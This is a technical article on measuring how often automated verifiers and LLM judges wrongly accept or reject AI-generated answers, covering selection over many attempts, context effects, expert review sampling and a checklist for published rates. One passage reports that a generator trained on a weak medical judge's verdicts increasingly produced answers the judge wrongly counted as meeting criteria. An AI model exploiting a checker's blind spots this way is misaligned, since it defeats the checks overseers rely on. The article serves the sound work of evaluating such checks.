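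*Checking the Checkers* cites a similar pattern for a verifier that works without reference answers. As the generators got stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83%.

Upgrading the generator can therefore increase the number of accepted solutions without making them more reliable. If a new generator is right 50% of the time instead of 20%, but its errors raise the FAR from 5% to 20%, 18% of accepted solutions are wrong in both cases.

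Correcting the new version's pass rate with the old version's error rates can increase the error in the estimated difference between the two versions. When Li tried this on 20 pairs of versions, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides any change in the verifier's behaviour by 1 − FAR − FRR, whose median was between 0.19 and 0.38 for these verifiers, so it multiplies the resulting error by about three to five.

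The verifier's context can change its error rates too. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to check mathematical solutions, sometimes after the model had checked and repaired a different solution earlier in the conversation. The instructions and the solution being checked stayed the same. The FRR was 2.8 to 11.5 points lower after a repair than after an unrelated exchange of similar length, and it fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording.

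False accepts became slightly more common. With the main wording, the three FARs were higher than with no earlier exchange, rising from 9.2% to 9.5%, from 9.9% to 11.5%, and from 3.1% to 4.3%. The last increase means over a third more false accepts. However, one model became stricter after a repair. It was one of two that the researchers had excluded, both of which barely responded to instructions to be strict or lenient. The blind test should therefore give the verifier the same context that it will have in use, including any earlier messages.

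### Selecting and training for acceptance

Many systems generate several attempts at a problem and submit the one with the highest verifier score. The selection effect occurs here too, because the highest score often goes to an attempt that the verifier overrates.

Suppose all *N* attempts at a problem are wrong and the verifier's errors on them are independent. The verifier accepts the highest-scoring attempt if even one of the *N* is above the threshold, so

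FAR after selection = 1 − (1 − FAR)^*N*

A verifier with a 5% false-accept rate has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong attempts if its errors are independent. The chance is lower if the attempts share the same mistake. On problems that the generator often solves, choosing the highest-scoring attempt can still help, since that attempt may be correct. The false accepts therefore concentrate on the problems that the generator solves least often.

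*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how verifier errors affect answer selection, using 32 answers from a small language model to each of 512 school mathematics questions. Without selection, about 21% of answers were right. Selection with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77%, the share of questions with at least one right answer. With 10% of the verdicts reversed, accuracy was only 53%.

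By the formula for single candidates, a FAR and FRR of 10% would leave about 30% of all accepted answers wrong, but 47% of the selected answers were wrong. The two figures differ because some questions are harder than others. On 23% of the questions, none of the 32 attempts was right, and the verifier has a 97% chance of accepting at least one of them if the reversals are independent.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that as attempts at a problem increase, the chance of ending up with a correct answer approaches a ceiling, which is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. If the generator solves a problem 20% of the time, and the verifier has a false-accept rate of 5% and a false-reject rate of 10%, the ceiling is 82%. Asking the verifier several times and taking a majority vote raises the ceiling only if voting reduces false accepts by a larger factor than correct accepts.

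An answer accepted only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as the share of wrong attempts times the false-accept rate (FAR), divided by the pass rate. If one attempt in 32 passes and the FAR is 1%, about 31% of accepted answers are wrong. At a FAR of 5%, wrong attempts alone would produce more than one pass in 32, so a single pass would be almost no evidence of a correct answer.

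Training a generator on the verifier's verdicts changes which candidates it produces, so those in the blind test set no longer resemble those in use, even if the set is still sealed. In one study cited by *Checking the Checkers*, a weak medical judge scored a generator's answers against lists of criteria during training. Among the criteria the judge newly counted as met, the share that were actually unmet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, and in another study, false accepts by a set of code tests didn't increase over 800 training steps. The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training.

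False accepts also seem to harm training more than false rejects do. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained a code generator on its own accepted programs. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the success rate on new problems by 2.57 points, while replacing them with copies of the remaining correct programs had no measurable effect.

### Reviewing a sample of accepted work

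The most direct check on a verifier in use is to have experts regularly review a random sample of the work it has accepted. This measures the share of accepted work that is wrong without assuming anything about the generator or the FAR.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied a system that checks each claim in a medical answer against European cardiology guidelines. They drew 300 accepted claims and had them judged by a second language model, which disputed 11. A practising internist then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict.

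| Accepted claims | In the sample of 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second model | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |

The reviewer found 5 errors in 100 claims, but disputed claims were overrepresented among them. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives an estimated error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Reviewing all the disputed claims is an efficient way to find errors, but the estimate has to correct for their overrepresentation. Only one expert did the review. Two of the five errors were the same wrong threshold in different answers, so the claims weren't fully independent.

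The 3.2% that Masimov and colleagues call a "miss rate" is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, not a FAR. In each run, the system flagged only 36 to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the expert confirmed across all runs. Some of these errors may not have occurred in every run, but the verifier probably missed a large share of the errors that did occur in a given run. The 3.2% was still low because most claims were correct to begin with.

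To estimate the FAR in use, the team also has to review a random sample of rejected candidates:

FAR = accepted share × wrong share of accepted / (accepted share × wrong share of accepted + rejected share × wrong share of rejected)

Mixing accepted and rejected candidates also keeps the reviewers from guessing the verifier's verdicts. Those verdicts can't replace many of the reviewers' labels. When Li combined the verdicts with 80 labelled tasks to compare two agent versions, the interval was only about 5% narrower than with the labels alone.

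The team should decide in advance when to test the verifier again. A reasonable rule is to run a new blind test whenever one of these things happens:

- The verifier's model, prompt, threshold or usual context changes.
- The generator changes version, receives a different kind of task, or starts to select or train on the verifier's verdicts.
- A regular review finds more errors than a limit set beforehand.

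Suppose 80% of candidates are correct and the blind FAR is 5%, so that 1.4% of accepted work should be wrong. The team reviews 100 accepted candidates a month and sets the limit for a retest at 4 wrong. If nothing has changed, each review has a 5% chance of triggering a retest. If the FAR has risen to 20%, the chance is 78%. With twelve reviews a year, nearly half of all years would have at least one false alarm, so the team should retest the verifier after an alarm before deciding whether to replace it. Regular reviews are needed even if the team changes nothing, because a commercial model can drift.

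### A checklist for published rates

| Item | What the publication should state | What may be wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | False accepts and wrong candidates tested; false rejects and correct candidates tested | The rate uses the wrong total, or the verifier rejects almost everything |
| Versions tried | All prompts, models and thresholds compared, including discarded ones | The rate belongs to the luckiest version |
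| Looks | How often results from the set reached the developers, and in how much detail | The "test set" has become a development set |
| Freeze date | When the verifier stopped changing, its exact version, and when the test took place | The tested verifier differs from the one in use |
| Source of errors | The generator and its version, any selection before submission, and whether the errors were natural or planted | The verifier faces harder errors in use |
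| Labels | Who assigned them, whether they saw the verdicts, and what changed after scoring | The labels share the verifier's mistakes, or someone corrected them selectively |
| Interval | An upper bound at a stated confidence that allows for related candidates | A few lucky verdicts produced the low rate |

If the number of versions or looks is missing, it is safest to assume that the figure comes from development. Even when both are reported, the true FAR may be well above the reported one. Suppose a grader's maker reports a FAR of 1%, based on 2 false accepts among 200 unrelated wrong solutions in a single sealed test. The 95% upper bound is 3.1%. At that bound, if the generator is right 20% of the time and the grader's FRR is 10%, up to 12% of the accepted solutions could be wrong.
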